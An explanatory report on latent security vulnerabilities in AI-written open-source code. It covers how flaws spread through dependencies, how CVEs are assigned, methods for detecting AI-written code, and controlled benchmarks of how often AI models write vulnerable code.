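# Latent vulnerabilities from AI-written code in open-source software: how to judge how many there are, how far they spread and who answers for them

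## Open-source dependencies, vulnerabilities and AI-written code

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, change and reuse under the terms of its licence. Programmers usually build much of an application from open-source packages, which are bundles of code that each do a particular job, such as reading dates or compressing images, and write the rest themselves. A mistake in a package is therefore present in every program that contains that package. A mistake that lets an outsider read private data, take control of a machine or stop a service is a vulnerability, and it is latent while it is in released code and nobody has publicly reported it.

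Since 2021, language models, AI systems that generate text and program code, have written a growing share of this code. People have always put flaws into packages by accident, so finding some in AI-written code is little evidence that the models have made packages less secure. An assessor needs to know whether the models add more flaws than people would have, how long those flaws last and how many programs inherit them. The answers depend on how code gets from its author to its users' computers.

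### From a pull request to other people's programs

In an invented example, a contributor wants to add a small function to an open-source package for building web servers. The function receives a file name, looks for that file in a certain folder and returns its contents.

The package's code is kept in a repository, a store of files with their full history. Many open-source repositories are on GitHub, a hosting site that Microsoft owns. The contributor doesn't have permission to change the original repository, so she makes a copy (a fork) and adds the function there. Each set of changes she saves is a commit, which has an author, a date and a short message. She then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge her changes into the project. GitHub's *Pull requests* describes this fork-and-pull model as popular in open source because newcomers can start work without arranging anything beforehand.

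The proposal now goes to the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept and are often unpaid. They see the discussion, the commits, the changed lines and the results of automatic checks. Some of these checks run the project's tests, and others may use static analysis, which inspects code without running it. For the contributor's function, a static analysis tool could trace the file name from where it enters the program to where the program opens the file, and warn that nothing restricts it along the way.

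Such a warning marks a possible flaw, which a person still has to confirm. The package may already clean up the file name in code the tool does not check. The tool can also miss a real flaw that matches none of its rules. MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a standard list of software weaknesses, notes in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* that a static analysis tool can find problems in code but not in a system's design or architecture. The number of warnings is therefore a poor estimate of the number of vulnerabilities, and may be too high or too low.

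GitHub's *About pull requests* explains that review happens before merging so that people can catch problems before they reach the main branch, the project's official line of code. Suppose the project runs no static analysis. A maintainer tries the function with a few ordinary file names, gets the right files back and approves the change. But the function never checks that the requested file is inside the folder, so some requests can return files the programmer meant to keep private. Ordinary tests miss this flaw because the function works correctly with ordinary names.

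The maintainer merges the change and later publishes a new version of the package in a registry, a public catalogue from which programmers' tools download packages. The main registry for JavaScript is npm. Version numbers there follow a convention called semantic versioning, which *Versions of dependencies* explains for users of Yarn, a tool that installs JavaScript packages. Each version has a major, minor and patch number. Maintainers raise the major number for a change that breaks existing uses, the minor number for a compatible addition and the patch number for a bug fix. This change adds a function, so the package goes from 2.3.1 to 2.4.0. The maintainer chooses the number based on what they believe about compatibility, so it doesn't show whether the new version is secure.

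A program that uses the package lists it in a file called a manifest, usually with a range of acceptable versions, such as 2.3.0 up to but excluding 3.0.0. Installers differ in how they choose a version within that range. Cargo, the installer for Rust, generally picks the highest version that satisfies all the ranges involved, according to *Item 21*, a guide to semantic versioning for Rust programmers. With an installer that works this way, a fresh installation can bring in version 2.4.0 and its flaw even though nobody using the package chose that version.

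Packages also use other packages. Suppose a blogging tool uses the web-server package, and a company builds its website on the blogging tool. The web-server package is a direct dependency of the blogging tool and a transitive dependency of the website, which contains it only because the blogging tool needs it. The company's programmers may never have heard of the package, let alone of the contributor. GitHub's *About the dependency graph* describes a display that can show how such a component came in and mark components with known vulnerabilities, which by definition exclude latent ones.

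A program can contain the flawed package without being open to attack. If the blogging tool never calls the new function, the company's website contains the flaw but cannot trigger it. A flaw that the program can trigger is called reachable.

Many projects also keep a lockfile, which records the exact version of every direct and transitive dependency. npm's *package-lock.json* describes the JavaScript version of this file, which gives every later installation the same tree of packages even if some of them have since released updates. Lockfiles therefore delay both flaws and repairs. A project locked to 2.3.1 avoids the flawed function until someone updates the lockfile, while a project locked to 2.4.0 keeps the flaw even after the maintainers publish a repaired 2.4.1. Whoever builds the final program also controls which versions are locked. Since version 12, npm has ignored any locked tree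 that a dependency ships inside its own package, so the makers of the blogging tool cannot hold the company to the versions they tested unless they bundle those packages into their own.

### How a flaw becomes a CVE

Some months later a security researcher discovers the flaw and tells the maintainers. If they agree that it is a vulnerability and intend to make it public, it should receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, which is public and made up of a year and a number. CVE Numbering Authorities, which include software companies, open-source foundations, researchers and national response teams, assign these identifiers.

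The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) give the first opportunity to assign a CVE identifier to the authority whose remit fits best, often the product's own supplier. If the vulnerability is already public and that authority declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body reviews the case and, if it finds a vulnerability, directs another authority to assign the identifier. Small projects usually have no authority of their own, but they can apply to one that MITRE runs as a last resort. MITRE will also accept a request from the discoverer if the supplier refuses to make one or cannot be reached.

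The rules affect what a count of CVEs can measure. Products that are vulnerable because they share the same code share one CVE, so the web-server package's flaw gets a single identifier whether three programs contain it or a hundred thousand. Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in a Java logging component that very many programs used, also had one CVE. Two projects that make the same mistake in separately written code should get two. Software that was never publicly available should get none, and general-purpose malicious code does not count as a vulnerability. Most importantly, the list includes only flaws that someone has found. It can grow because there are more flaws, because more people are searching or because people report flaws more diligently.

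A CWE, short for Common Weakness Enumeration, is a class of mistake. The contributor's mistake is an example of path traversal, CWE-22. Another class is SQL injection, in which a program lets outside input act as a command to its database. One CWE entry can be the root cause of many CVEs, according to MITRE, since the same kind of mistake recurs in many products.

MITRE calls the class a weakness and reserves "vulnerability" for a specific instance in a specific product that an attacker can exploit. In an older set of answers, MITRE added that a weakness may have no bearing on security, and becomes a vulnerability only in deployed software, where attackers may be able to reach it, and under the right conditions. If the contributor had written her function in a private script and used it only with file names she typed herself, the code would contain the same CWE but endanger nobody. CWEs found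 in isolated pieces of code are therefore weaker evidence of exploitable flaws than CVEs are, but researchers can measure them much sooner.

### AI tools and the four quantities

AI-written code includes both suggestions that a programmer accepts from a language model and changes that a coding agent makes. When GitHub launched Copilot as a technical preview in June 2021, the tool suggested whole lines or entire functions as the programmer typed (GitHub, 2021). The programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion and committed the result as her own. A coding agent reads a repository, edits files, runs tests and proposes changes by itself. GitHub opened its Copilot coding agent to public preview in May 2025 and to all paying subscribers that September. A user assigns it a written task, and the agent works in its own cloud environment, adds commits to a draft pull request and asks for a review.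 GitHub designed it so that the person who requested the work could not approve it. By September 2026 agents had written the first draft of more than two in five new pull requests on GitHub, according to the company's own count, reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Agents tend to leave explicit traces, such as a co-author's name on a commit (*Agentic Much?*, 2026), whereas an accepted suggestion usually leaves none.

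To judge the risk from this code, an assessor needs four quantities. The first is the amount of AI-written code that has entered open-source projects. The second is its flaw rate, the share of files, pull requests or other units that contain a vulnerability, compared with the rate for similar human-written code. The assessor must state the unit because a pull request may change one line or fifty files, so a rate per pull request differs from a rate per file. The third is the flaw lifetime, the time from a flaw's introduction to its removal. The fourth is the number of programs that depend on the code.

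None of these quantities is much use alone. A single flaw in a package that thousands of others depend on can do far more harm than badly flawed code in a demonstration project that nobody installs. The first three quantities determine the stock of flaws, the number of latent vulnerabilities present at a given time, and the fourth determines how many programs those flaws can affect. The quantities may also be correlated. For example, popular packages may get stricter review, which would lower the flaw rate in the code that the most programs depend on. Multiplying the quantities' averages can therefore give a badly wrong estimate.

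### Why the comparison is with other code

The flaw rate of AI-written code can inform policy only when compared with a human baseline, the rate at which people would have introduced flaws in comparable work. If 3% of AI-written changes contain a vulnerability, that is worse than a human baseline of 1% but better than one of 5%. The work has to be comparable because some code is more exposed to attack. Web server code constantly handles untrusted input, while code for a plotting library mostly does not, so a comparison across different projects could reflect differences between the projects rather than between AI and human programmers.

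*Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) deals with part of this problem by comparing 6,774 merged pull requests from coding agents with 5,044 human ones from the same repositories and period. This holds the project and date roughly constant but not the task, since people may give agents the easier jobs and keep the delicate ones. Some of the "human" pull requests may also contain suggestions from a completion tool that left no trace, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

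Even a perfect human baseline answers only one question, whether a model did the job more or less safely than a person would have. Some AI-written code replaces nothing. Without the tool, the contributor might have found the function too tedious to write, and the package would have gone without it. For that code the alternative is no code, which has no flaws. The net effect on the number of flawed changes is then:

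extra flawed changes = (AI-written changes × AI flaw rate) − (changes people would have written instead × human flaw rate)

To illustrate with invented figures how much the second term matters, suppose models write 1,000 changes and 2% of the changes people write contain a vulnerability.

| AI flaw rate | Flawed AI-written changes | Extra, if people would have written all 1,000 | Extra, if people would have written only 600 |
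|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30 | 10 | 18 |
| 2% | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 1.5% | 15 | −5 | 3 |

In the bottom row, each AI-written change is safer on average than a human-written one, but the number of flaws still rises because there is more code. A maintainer reviewing one pull request can reasonably ignore that total and ask whether the change is as safe as a person's would be, but someone responsible for the security of open-source software as a whole has to take the total into account.

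Nobody can observe how much code would have gone unwritten without AI, but the growth in volume suggests that the amount is large. EconoTimes reported that GitHub counted 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Commits are a rough measure, since one can contain anything from a single line to a whole program, and much of the new code may sit in repositories that no other program uses.

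Without an AI tool, a programmer might sometimes have used a well-tested package from the registry instead of writing a new function. The fair comparison is then between the AI-written code and that package, which may have had years of scrutiny but may also bring in a dozen transitive dependencies. Extra code can also reduce the number of flaws, since agents write tests and fix bugs. A count of the vulnerabilities that AI-written code adds should subtract the old ones it removes.

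## Identifying which code an AI wrote

Git, the program that keeps a repository's history, records who saved each change and when, but not whether that person or a language model wrote the code. Researchers who want to count AI-written code, or measure how often it is vulnerable, therefore have to infer its origin. They use marks that AI tools leave in commits, comments in which programmers credit a tool, classifiers based on the code's style, and statements by developers and companies. Their estimates of AI's share of new code range from under 1% to 75%, largely because each method covers different code.

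### Marks in commits and pull requests

Coding agents leave different traces in a repository. GitHub's Copilot agent commits from its own account, so the author field names it. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, usually commits under the programmer's name and adds a commit trailer, a line in the commit message that names Claude as co-author. Aider, an open-source tool, often adds "(aider)" after the programmer's name in the commit history. Other tools leave only a configuration file.

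Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched for all four kinds of mark in an archive of more than 180 million repositories and checked 495 matches by hand. The matches on an agent's account were all correct. Matches on message signatures were correct 75% of the time in the October 2025 sample and 90% in the April 2026 sample. Matches on name suffixes were correct 79% and 87% of the time, and some of the errors involved people whose first name is Claude.

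A mark is therefore good evidence that a tool took part, but its absence does little to show that a person worked alone. In the October 2025 data, a search for Claude Code's account found 28,154 commits. Including signatures in commit messages raised the total to 850,157, about thirty times as many, and neither search finds commits whose authors switched the signature off. Copilot's suggestions are even harder to detect. By December 2024, 92,276 projects contained its configuration file, but Copilot left marks in fewer than 0.5% of commits.

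Whether researchers count commits or pull requests also affects how common each tool appears. Khosravani and Mockus compared their commit counts with a separate census of pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. OpenAI's Codex had opened 814,522 pull requests but left marks on only 843 commits, while Claude Code had 850,157 marked commits and only 5,137 pull requests. One cause is squash merging, in which a maintainer combines a pull request's commits into one, which can remove the agent's name. Commit counts therefore over-represent Claude Code, and pull request counts from that period over-represent Codex.

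*State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), by the commercial tracker Amplifying, attributes 83% of all visible agent output on public GitHub to Claude Code. Part of that lead arises because Claude Code signs its work by default, while most work done in the Cursor editor and Codex's command-line tool appears under the developer's own name.

Even a correct mark covers a whole commit and doesn't show which lines the model wrote. The wording can also mislead, because other projects use the Linux kernel's disclosure tag, "Assisted-by", to thank people. Nesbitt (2026), in *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages*, discarded a match that credited Daniel Stenberg, a human programmer.

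Security research has the same limits. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), an audit of 6,699 repositories, includes a commit only if a tool left an explicit trace in its metadata. The Vibe Security Radar, which tracks published CVEs back to AI-written commits, depends on similar traces. A flaw rate from such data applies only to AI-written code that carries a trace. The rate for the rest could be higher or lower, depending on who turns off the attribution and why.

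### Comments that credit a tool

Before agents signed commits, researchers searched source files for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT". Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, ran such a search in February 2024 and found 82,413 files. ChatGPT accounted for 91.7% of them and Copilot for 6.9%, probably because programmers can easily note the source when they copy code from a chat window, while Copilot's suggestions appear as they type. The method over-represents chatbots and misses code that was pasted without such a comment.

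GitHub's search engine also distorts the count, because it returns at most 1,000 files per query. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) searched for tool names combined with verbs such as "generated" and "suggested" and collected 66,960 matches in Python and JavaScript. The cap cuts off results for common phrases, so the total can't be used to estimate how much AI-written code exists. Comments are more useful for finding examples to inspect, since they are next to the code in question.

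### Classifiers that judge style

A classifier examines the code itself, so it can find AI-written code that isn't labelled as such. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, built one for Python functions. They had a language model describe human-written functions, many of them from 2018, in English. A second model then wrote a new function from each description. Because both functions in a pair do the same job, the classifier has to learn differences in style. The team applied it to 31 million functions that GitHub users had written or substantially changed between 2019 and 2024.

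Any classifier makes mistakes in both directions, so the share of functions it flags is not the share that AI wrote. Daniotti and colleagues correct for this with a formula:

AI share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

The true-positive rate is the share of AI-written functions that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of human-written functions that it flags. In a hypothetical example, if a classifier flags 80% of AI-written functions and 5% of human-written ones, and it flags 35% of a year's functions, the corrected share of AI-written functions is (35 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 40%.

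By this method, AI wrote an estimated 30.1% of the Python functions that US contributors added in December 2024, compared with 24.3% in Germany and 11.7% in China. The version published in *Science*, *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), puts the US figure at 29%. The US estimates start near zero in 2020, as expected, and jump after the releases of Copilot and ChatGPT. A search for marks would have missed most of this code. In data from the same month, Khosravani and Mockus found few signed commits apart from those made automatically by Replit, an app-building service.

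The correction works only if the classifier's error rates are the same on real code as on the test set. The AI examples came from GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4, and later models may write differently. People's style may also change as they read more AI-written code. The classifier covers only functions in which a commit changed more than 80% of the lines, so it leaves out small edits.

### *AI Code in the Wild*

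In December 2025 Wang and colleagues published *AI Code in the Wild*, which uses a classifier to study AI-written code and vulnerabilities together. They collected every file that changed between January 2022 and mid-2025 in the 1,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars (users' bookmarks). They also collected more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs, each with the vulnerable code and its repair.

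For the repositories, Wang and colleagues report an AI file rate, which is the percentage of files in the final version of the code that the classifier labels AI-written. It was 45% for TypeScript and C#, about 33% for JavaScript and PHP, 27% for C and 25% for Java. They suggest that models do best in highly structured languages with strict types, but Java is one of these and has the lowest rate. The rate also varied by file purpose, from 39% for documentation and 34% for core program logic to 22% for tests and 10% for configuration and data. These figures don't fit the paper's abstract, which says that tests are one of the places where AI-written code concentrates and that core logic is mostly human-written.

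Among the CVE-linked changes, people introduced over 75% of the vulnerabilities. AI's share of introductions was higher than its share of repairs in every language, by 7.6 percentage points in C#, 4.9 in PHP and 0.4 in Rust. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's timeline, which shows AI's repair rate 3 to 5 points above its introduction rate throughout 2022 and still above it for most of 2023.

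AI-labelled flaws clustered in a few classes. The classifier attributed 51% of CWE-1236 cases (errors in escaping output) and 43% of CWE-916 cases (weak hashing) to AI. Median severity on CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10, was nearly the same, at 7.0 for flaws attributed to AI and 7.1 for those attributed to people. Attackers could reach 86.8% of the AI-labelled flaws over a network, compared with 80.8% of the others.

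### How far its classifier can support these results

The classifier combines five existing detectors of AI-generated content. If the most precise detector is at least 90% confident that a file is AI-written, the classifier flags the file. Otherwise, it uses a weighted vote of all five. On a test set with equal numbers of AI-written and human-written files, 71.6% of the files it flagged were AI-written (its precision), and it flagged 72.2% of the AI-written files (its recall).

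These two numbers imply a false-positive rate of about 29%. Given 100 AI-written files and 100 human-written ones, the classifier flags 72 of the AI-written files. If those make up 71.6% of everything it flags, it must also flag about 29 human-written files.

That looks tolerable on a test set split evenly between AI and human code, but real code is rarely split that way. Suppose AI wrote 100 of a repository's 1,000 files. The classifier correctly flags about 72 of those and wrongly flags about 258 of the 900 human files (29%). It therefore flags 33% of the files as AI-written when the true share is 10%, and fewer than a quarter of its flags are correct. In a repository with no AI-written code, it would still flag about 29% of the files.

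The reported rates of 25% to 45% are close to that floor. If the error rates from the test set held, the correction that Daniotti and colleagues use would lower TypeScript's rate from 45% to 39% and Java's from 25% to about −7%. A share can't be negative, so the error rates on the real files must have been different. The classifier flagged 10% of configuration files, so it can't have flagged 29% of the human-written ones.

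The human samples in the test set date from 2008 to 2010, and nobody has measured the error rates on modern code. Modern human code could be wrongly flagged as AI-written less often, or more often, for instance because automatic formatting tools have made it more uniform.

The timing also makes the figures less credible. The AI file rate peaked in the third quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT came out that November, in both the static and system languages (a group that includes C, C++ and Java) and the declarative languages, which describe data or documents. Copilot was already available, but a peak before the main wave of tools is more likely to come from human code wrongly flagged as AI-written. In another series in the paper, AI's contribution is 60% to 68% throughout 2022.

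The finding that people introduced over 75% of the vulnerabilities is therefore weak evidence about AI. A classifier that flags 29% of human code as AI-written would attribute more than a quarter of the flaws to AI even if people had written all of them. The result is consistent with AI having introduced none of the flaws or, if the false-positive rate on this code was much lower, a sizeable minority. Even perfect labels would not show whether AI or people write safer code, because a CVE often appears years after the flaw and much of the sampled code may be older than the AI tools.

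False positives also make the comparison of severity less reliable. If people wrote most of the code in the "AI" group, the two groups will look alike even if AI and human code differ. Where the groups do differ, as in network exposure, the reason may be that the classifier flags web code more often.

### Newer classifiers

In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a detector with far fewer false alarms. They trained one copy of a small code model on AI-written files and another on human files. For each token, a word or fragment of code, the detector compares the probabilities the two copies assign, then combines these comparisons into a score for the file. The team set the threshold so that 1% of human files would exceed it. On 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, the detector flagged between 0.55% and 0.81%, depending on the version. *AI Code in the Wild*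 lacks this kind of check on real human code.

The tradeoff is that it misses about half of what it looks for. The table applies the published error rates to the same 1,000 files, 100 of them AI-written. The last row uses an outside benchmark of files that people and AI wrote together, which Xu and colleagues had not used for training.

| Classifier and test | AI files found | AI files missed | Human files wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
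|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Code in the Wild* | 72 | 28 | 258 | 22% |
| Xu and colleagues, own test set | 48 | 52 | 9 | 84% |
| Xu and colleagues, outside benchmark | 19 | 81 | 9 | 68% |

Partial edits cause most of the difficulty. The detector does well on files that a model wrote from scratch but badly where a model filled a gap in a person's code, because the model adopts the surrounding names and layout. In the outside benchmark, the typical AI-written passage was two lines long. The detector also relies on comments, and deleting them cut the share of AI files that its basic version found from 47% to 21%. It can't reliably identify individual AI-written lines, since it wrongly flagged 17% of human lines. In the worst-affected programming language, false alarms on whole files were about ten times as common as the average.

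Other detectors are also less reliable on unfamiliar code. *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken, 2026) describes a detector that achieved an F1 score of 0.789 in a contest on unseen programming languages and subject areas, where the organisers' baseline scored 0.305. F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1. On *AICD Bench* (2026), a collection of 2 million samples from 77 models, the best detector did worse than random guessing when the test code differed from the training code. A classifier over-represents models and languages that resemble its training data, which becomes more outdated with each new generation of models.

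### What developers and companies say

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used coding agents daily at work. This doesn't translate into a share of code, because someone who runs an agent every day may keep all of its output or almost none of it. Surveys also favour the tools that respondents remember using, so they may undercount completion features that work in the background.

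Companies report what share of their code AI writes, and their figures are the highest. Google reports that agents generate 75% of its new code, according to Sun and colleagues, who do not say whether Google counts lines, files or changes. The figure covers only Google's internal work and reflects the tools its engineers have. Google also sells AI coding tools, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a high share.

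Outsiders can't check such claims, because most company code is private. About 82% of the source code on GitHub is in private repositories, according to heise online's *GitHub: "Generative AI is now the standard"*. The closest thing to a cross-check is a comparison by Daniotti and colleagues, who found their estimate of about 30% for US Python code similar to what Microsoft and Google were claiming in 2025. Google's 75% covers only Google's own code, and applying it to open-source packages would give a share far higher than anyone has measured there.

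### AI's share of new public code

Several counts of AI use in public code extend into 2026. RedMonk, an industry analyst firm, examined about 24,000 commits to fifteen large infrastructure projects. Nesbitt searched 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the most depended-on packages from sixteen registries. Conffab's *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* relays figures for all of public GitHub, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI developers' open repositories. Amplifying samples recent public pull requests and publishes running results in *Agent Trends*. All of these counts rely on marks of AI use, so each share is a minimum for the code it covers.

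| New code counted | Period | Share with an AI mark | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits, 15 infrastructure projects | January to June 2026 | under 1% | RedMonk |
| Commits, most-depended-on packages | August 2025 | 0.5% | Nesbitt |
| Commits, most-depended-on packages | July 2026 | 5.3% | Nesbitt |
| Commits, all public GitHub | March 2026 | about 5% | Conffab |
| Pull requests, AI developers' projects | April to June 2026 | 17% | *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* |
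| Pull requests, public sample | late September 2026 | 32.5% | Amplifying |
| Pull requests, public sample | late November 2026 | 17.8% | Amplifying |

The fall in the last two rows probably doesn't reflect a fall in AI use. In late October Amplifying counted 12,966 pull requests a week from the Copilot agent and 27,021 from Google's agent, Jules. A month later the counts were 170 and 9. Two major products are unlikely to have lost nearly all their users within weeks, and a change in the marks that the tracker searches for would produce the same numbers, though Amplifying presents Copilot's decline as real. Its method notes, *Coding Agents Index*, also say that the tracker's larger estimates can vary by 30% to 40% between runs. GitHub doesn't depend on outside marks for its own products, and it put the share for September at more than two in five.

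The commit figures for all of GitHub date from spring and are probably too low by now. In February, *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026) estimated that Claude Code alone accounted for 4% of public commits and forecast that its share of daily commits would exceed 20% by the end of the year.

The packages that many programs depend on matter more for the security of shared components than GitHub as a whole. Nesbitt found a marked share of 4.1% in these packages for the first half of 2026, several times RedMonk's figure for the same months. The choice of projects explains most of the difference. When Nesbitt applied the wider set of search terms to RedMonk's fifteen projects, the share rose only to 1.05%.

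AI use is also very uneven across these packages. Ten repositories produced 41% of the marked commits over the year, while about four in five active repositories had none. NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, had the highest share among the large registries at 6.8%, but the share drops to 0.9% if repositories under Microsoft's accounts are excluded.

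## Controlled tests of how often AI tools write vulnerable code

In a controlled test, researchers give AI models a set of programming tasks and check each answer for vulnerabilities, so they know which code an AI wrote. Every model gets the same tasks, so none scores badly because it worked on riskier projects. In tests from 2026, models left a vulnerability in roughly a quarter to just over half of their answers when nobody asked for secure code. Those rates apply to tasks that researchers chose because they are easy to get wrong.

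### Static analysis and prepared attacks

Researchers mostly check the code either by running static analysis on it or by starting the finished program and attacking it with inputs prepared in advance. To test the web-server function that returns any file a request names, for example, they would plant a file outside the permitted folder, request it, and check whether its contents came back.

Static analysis can overcount vulnerabilities through false alarms and undercount them through missed flaws. It also doesn't run the code, so a model can pass with a function that is harmless only because it doesn't work.

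A successful attack proves that a vulnerability exists. As Sun and colleagues point out, a program that withstands the attacks may still have flaws that the prepared inputs don't trigger, so this method mostly undercounts. One flaw can also hide another. In an application from their tests, a missing permission check exposes the private data, and the separate test for badly protected credentials then finds nothing.

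Attack tests usually count a program as a success only if it works and resists every attack. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 80 work and 60 of those resist every attack. The model scores 60%, and 25% of its working programs have a known flaw. The 40% failure rate is not a flaw rate, because half of the failed programs don't work.

### Early experiments with Copilot and Codex

Pearce and colleagues published the first widely cited figure in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021). They wrote 89 scenarios in which a programmer could easily introduce a serious weakness, had Copilot complete them and checked the resulting 1,689 programs, mostly with static analysis. About 40% were vulnerable, but the study did not compare them with programs written by people.

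Two user studies tested how AI assistants affect the security of the code people write, with partly conflicting results. Perry and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people security-related tasks such as encrypting text and querying a database. Those with an assistant based on Codex, the OpenAI model family behind early Copilot, wrote less secure code on most tasks than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval and colleagues (2022) had 58 students write a shopping-list program in C, some of them with a Codex assistant. The assisted students produced severe security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others.

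The choice of tasks may explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. Perry and colleagues picked problems in which security was the main difficulty, while coding a shopping list is closer to ordinary programming. Both studies were small, and both used models that are now several generations old.

### Veracode's tests, 2025 to 2026

Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, has run the best-known current series of tests since July 2025. In the first round, models introduced a vulnerability in 45% of cases (Veracode, 2025). Veracode has a commercial interest in the results, since it uses its reports to recommend its own products as a remedy for insecure AI-written code.

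Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes tests in which a model completes a function from a comment describing what the function should do. The 80 tasks cover four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four classes of flaw, with five tasks for each combination. The flaws are SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting (a web page includes outside text that a browser then runs as code) and log injection (outside text reaches a log file unfiltered and can create false entries). The prompts don't mention security, and Veracode checks the answers with its own static analysis tool. The company tests models alone, without the tools, tests or human review that a coding agent's work might get.

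The average pass rate, the share of tasks without a detected flaw, was 55% in spring 2026 and 56% in July. In October, Veracode (2026) reported the first meaningful gain of the series, to an average of 62%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first place at 73%, while the lowest-ranked models still scored between 44% and 50%.

This gain is hard to find in the detailed results. In *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, the blogger Vonk (2026) checked the October arithmetic. The 18 models' scores do average 62%, but the scores for the four classes of flaw average only 50.4% and those for the four languages 52.9%. The same gap appears in earlier editions.

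| Pass rate | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |
| Average of the four classes | 49% | 49% | 50% |
| Published overall average | 55% | 56% | 62% |

Vonk suggests that the classes may have different numbers of tasks or different weights. But in the spring design, each class and each language has 20 tasks, so both sets of figures should average out to the overall rate. A possible explanation is that the breakdowns include older models while the overall average covers only the newest. In that case, the new models may have improved by more than the breakdowns show, but nobody outside Veracode can tell in which classes.

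Veracode also changed the list of models it tested, from 11 in July to 18 in October, so part of the six-point rise may reflect its choice of models. Comparing successive models from one company avoids this problem. *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 62% in July, so Opus 5.5 scored 11 points higher. OpenAI's models made almost no progress over a longer period. GPT-5 Mini scored 72% in October 2025, GPT-5.5 scored 68% in July 2026 and GPT-6-Sol scored 73% in October 2026.

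Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) gives the previous year's best score as 72%, so this year's 73% is a rise of one point, which is less than one task out of 80. Veracode's announcement calls 73% a record but gives the previous high as 68%.

Other traits of a model made little difference in July. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports 51% for models specialised in coding and 52% for general ones, and averages between 51% and 53% for small, medium and large models. Models that reason step by step did somewhat better than those that don't, at 56% against 51%. Java remained the weakest language, at 30%, while Python had 63%. Veracode hypothesises that models learned Java from large amounts of code that predates modern security practice.

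The company attributes the low scores on cross-site scripting and log injection to the need to follow data through a program. A model can avoid SQL injection by using a familiar safe pattern, but to prevent log injection it has to trace which values come from outside and where they go. The test's design may also lower the scores, because each task is a single function, and whether its input needs cleaning can depend on code that the task doesn't include. Some of the recorded failures may therefore not be flaws in a complete program.

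### Attacking complete programs with BaxBench

BaxBench, which Vero and colleagues published in 2025, avoids that ambiguity by having models write a complete backend, the part of a web application that runs on a server. The benchmark has 392 tasks, covering 28 scenarios in each of 14 programming frameworks, according to *MACGen* (2026), a study that uses it. Functional tests check whether each program works, and prepared attacks then check whether it is secure. In the original results, attacks succeeded on average against about half of each model's working programs.

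*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports three runs of the 28 scenarios from October 2026. One called a model directly and had it use FastAPI, a Python framework. The other two used a coding agent, one with FastAPI and one with Flask, another Python framework. Each run included a version with no security reminder and one with a reminder written to match the attacks.

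| Run | Secure among working programs, no reminder | Secure among working programs, matched reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call, FastAPI | 17 of 26 (65%) | 23 of 27 (85%) |
| Agent, FastAPI | 16 of 23 (70%) | 20 of 22 (91%) |
| Agent, Flask | 18 of 24 (75%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |

Without a reminder, attacks broke between 25% and 35% of the working programs, down from half in 2025. Each run covers only 28 programs in one framework, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Sun and colleagues also say that newer models produce fewer vulnerabilities in such tests, though still a significant number.

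The true share of flawed programs in these runs could be higher than reported. In the direct run without a reminder, the attack tests were inconclusive for five of the 28 programs. Based on the published percentages, at least three of those five must be among the 17 counted as secure.

The matched reminder is an optimistic case, because a programmer doesn't normally know which attacks a program will face. The study's own method instead gives the model relevant security requirements from a knowledge base. It raised the secure share of working programs to between 83% and 86%, but fewer programs worked. In the three runs, 18, 15 and 16 programs were both correct and secure, compared with 17, 16 and 18 without a reminder. The matched reminder also reduced the number of working programs in the Flask run, where the number both correct and secure fell from 18 to 15. A higher secure share among working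 programs can therefore leave the user with no more usable programs.

### How nearby code affects an agent's work

Each BaxBench task is to write a new program in an empty folder, but an agent working on an open-source package reads the existing code first. Pearce and colleagues had already found that a secure or vulnerable example in the prompt changed the security of Copilot's suggestions. In November 2026, Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested whether the same holds for agents that explore a repository by themselves. They kept each task the same and varied only the security of the surrounding code.

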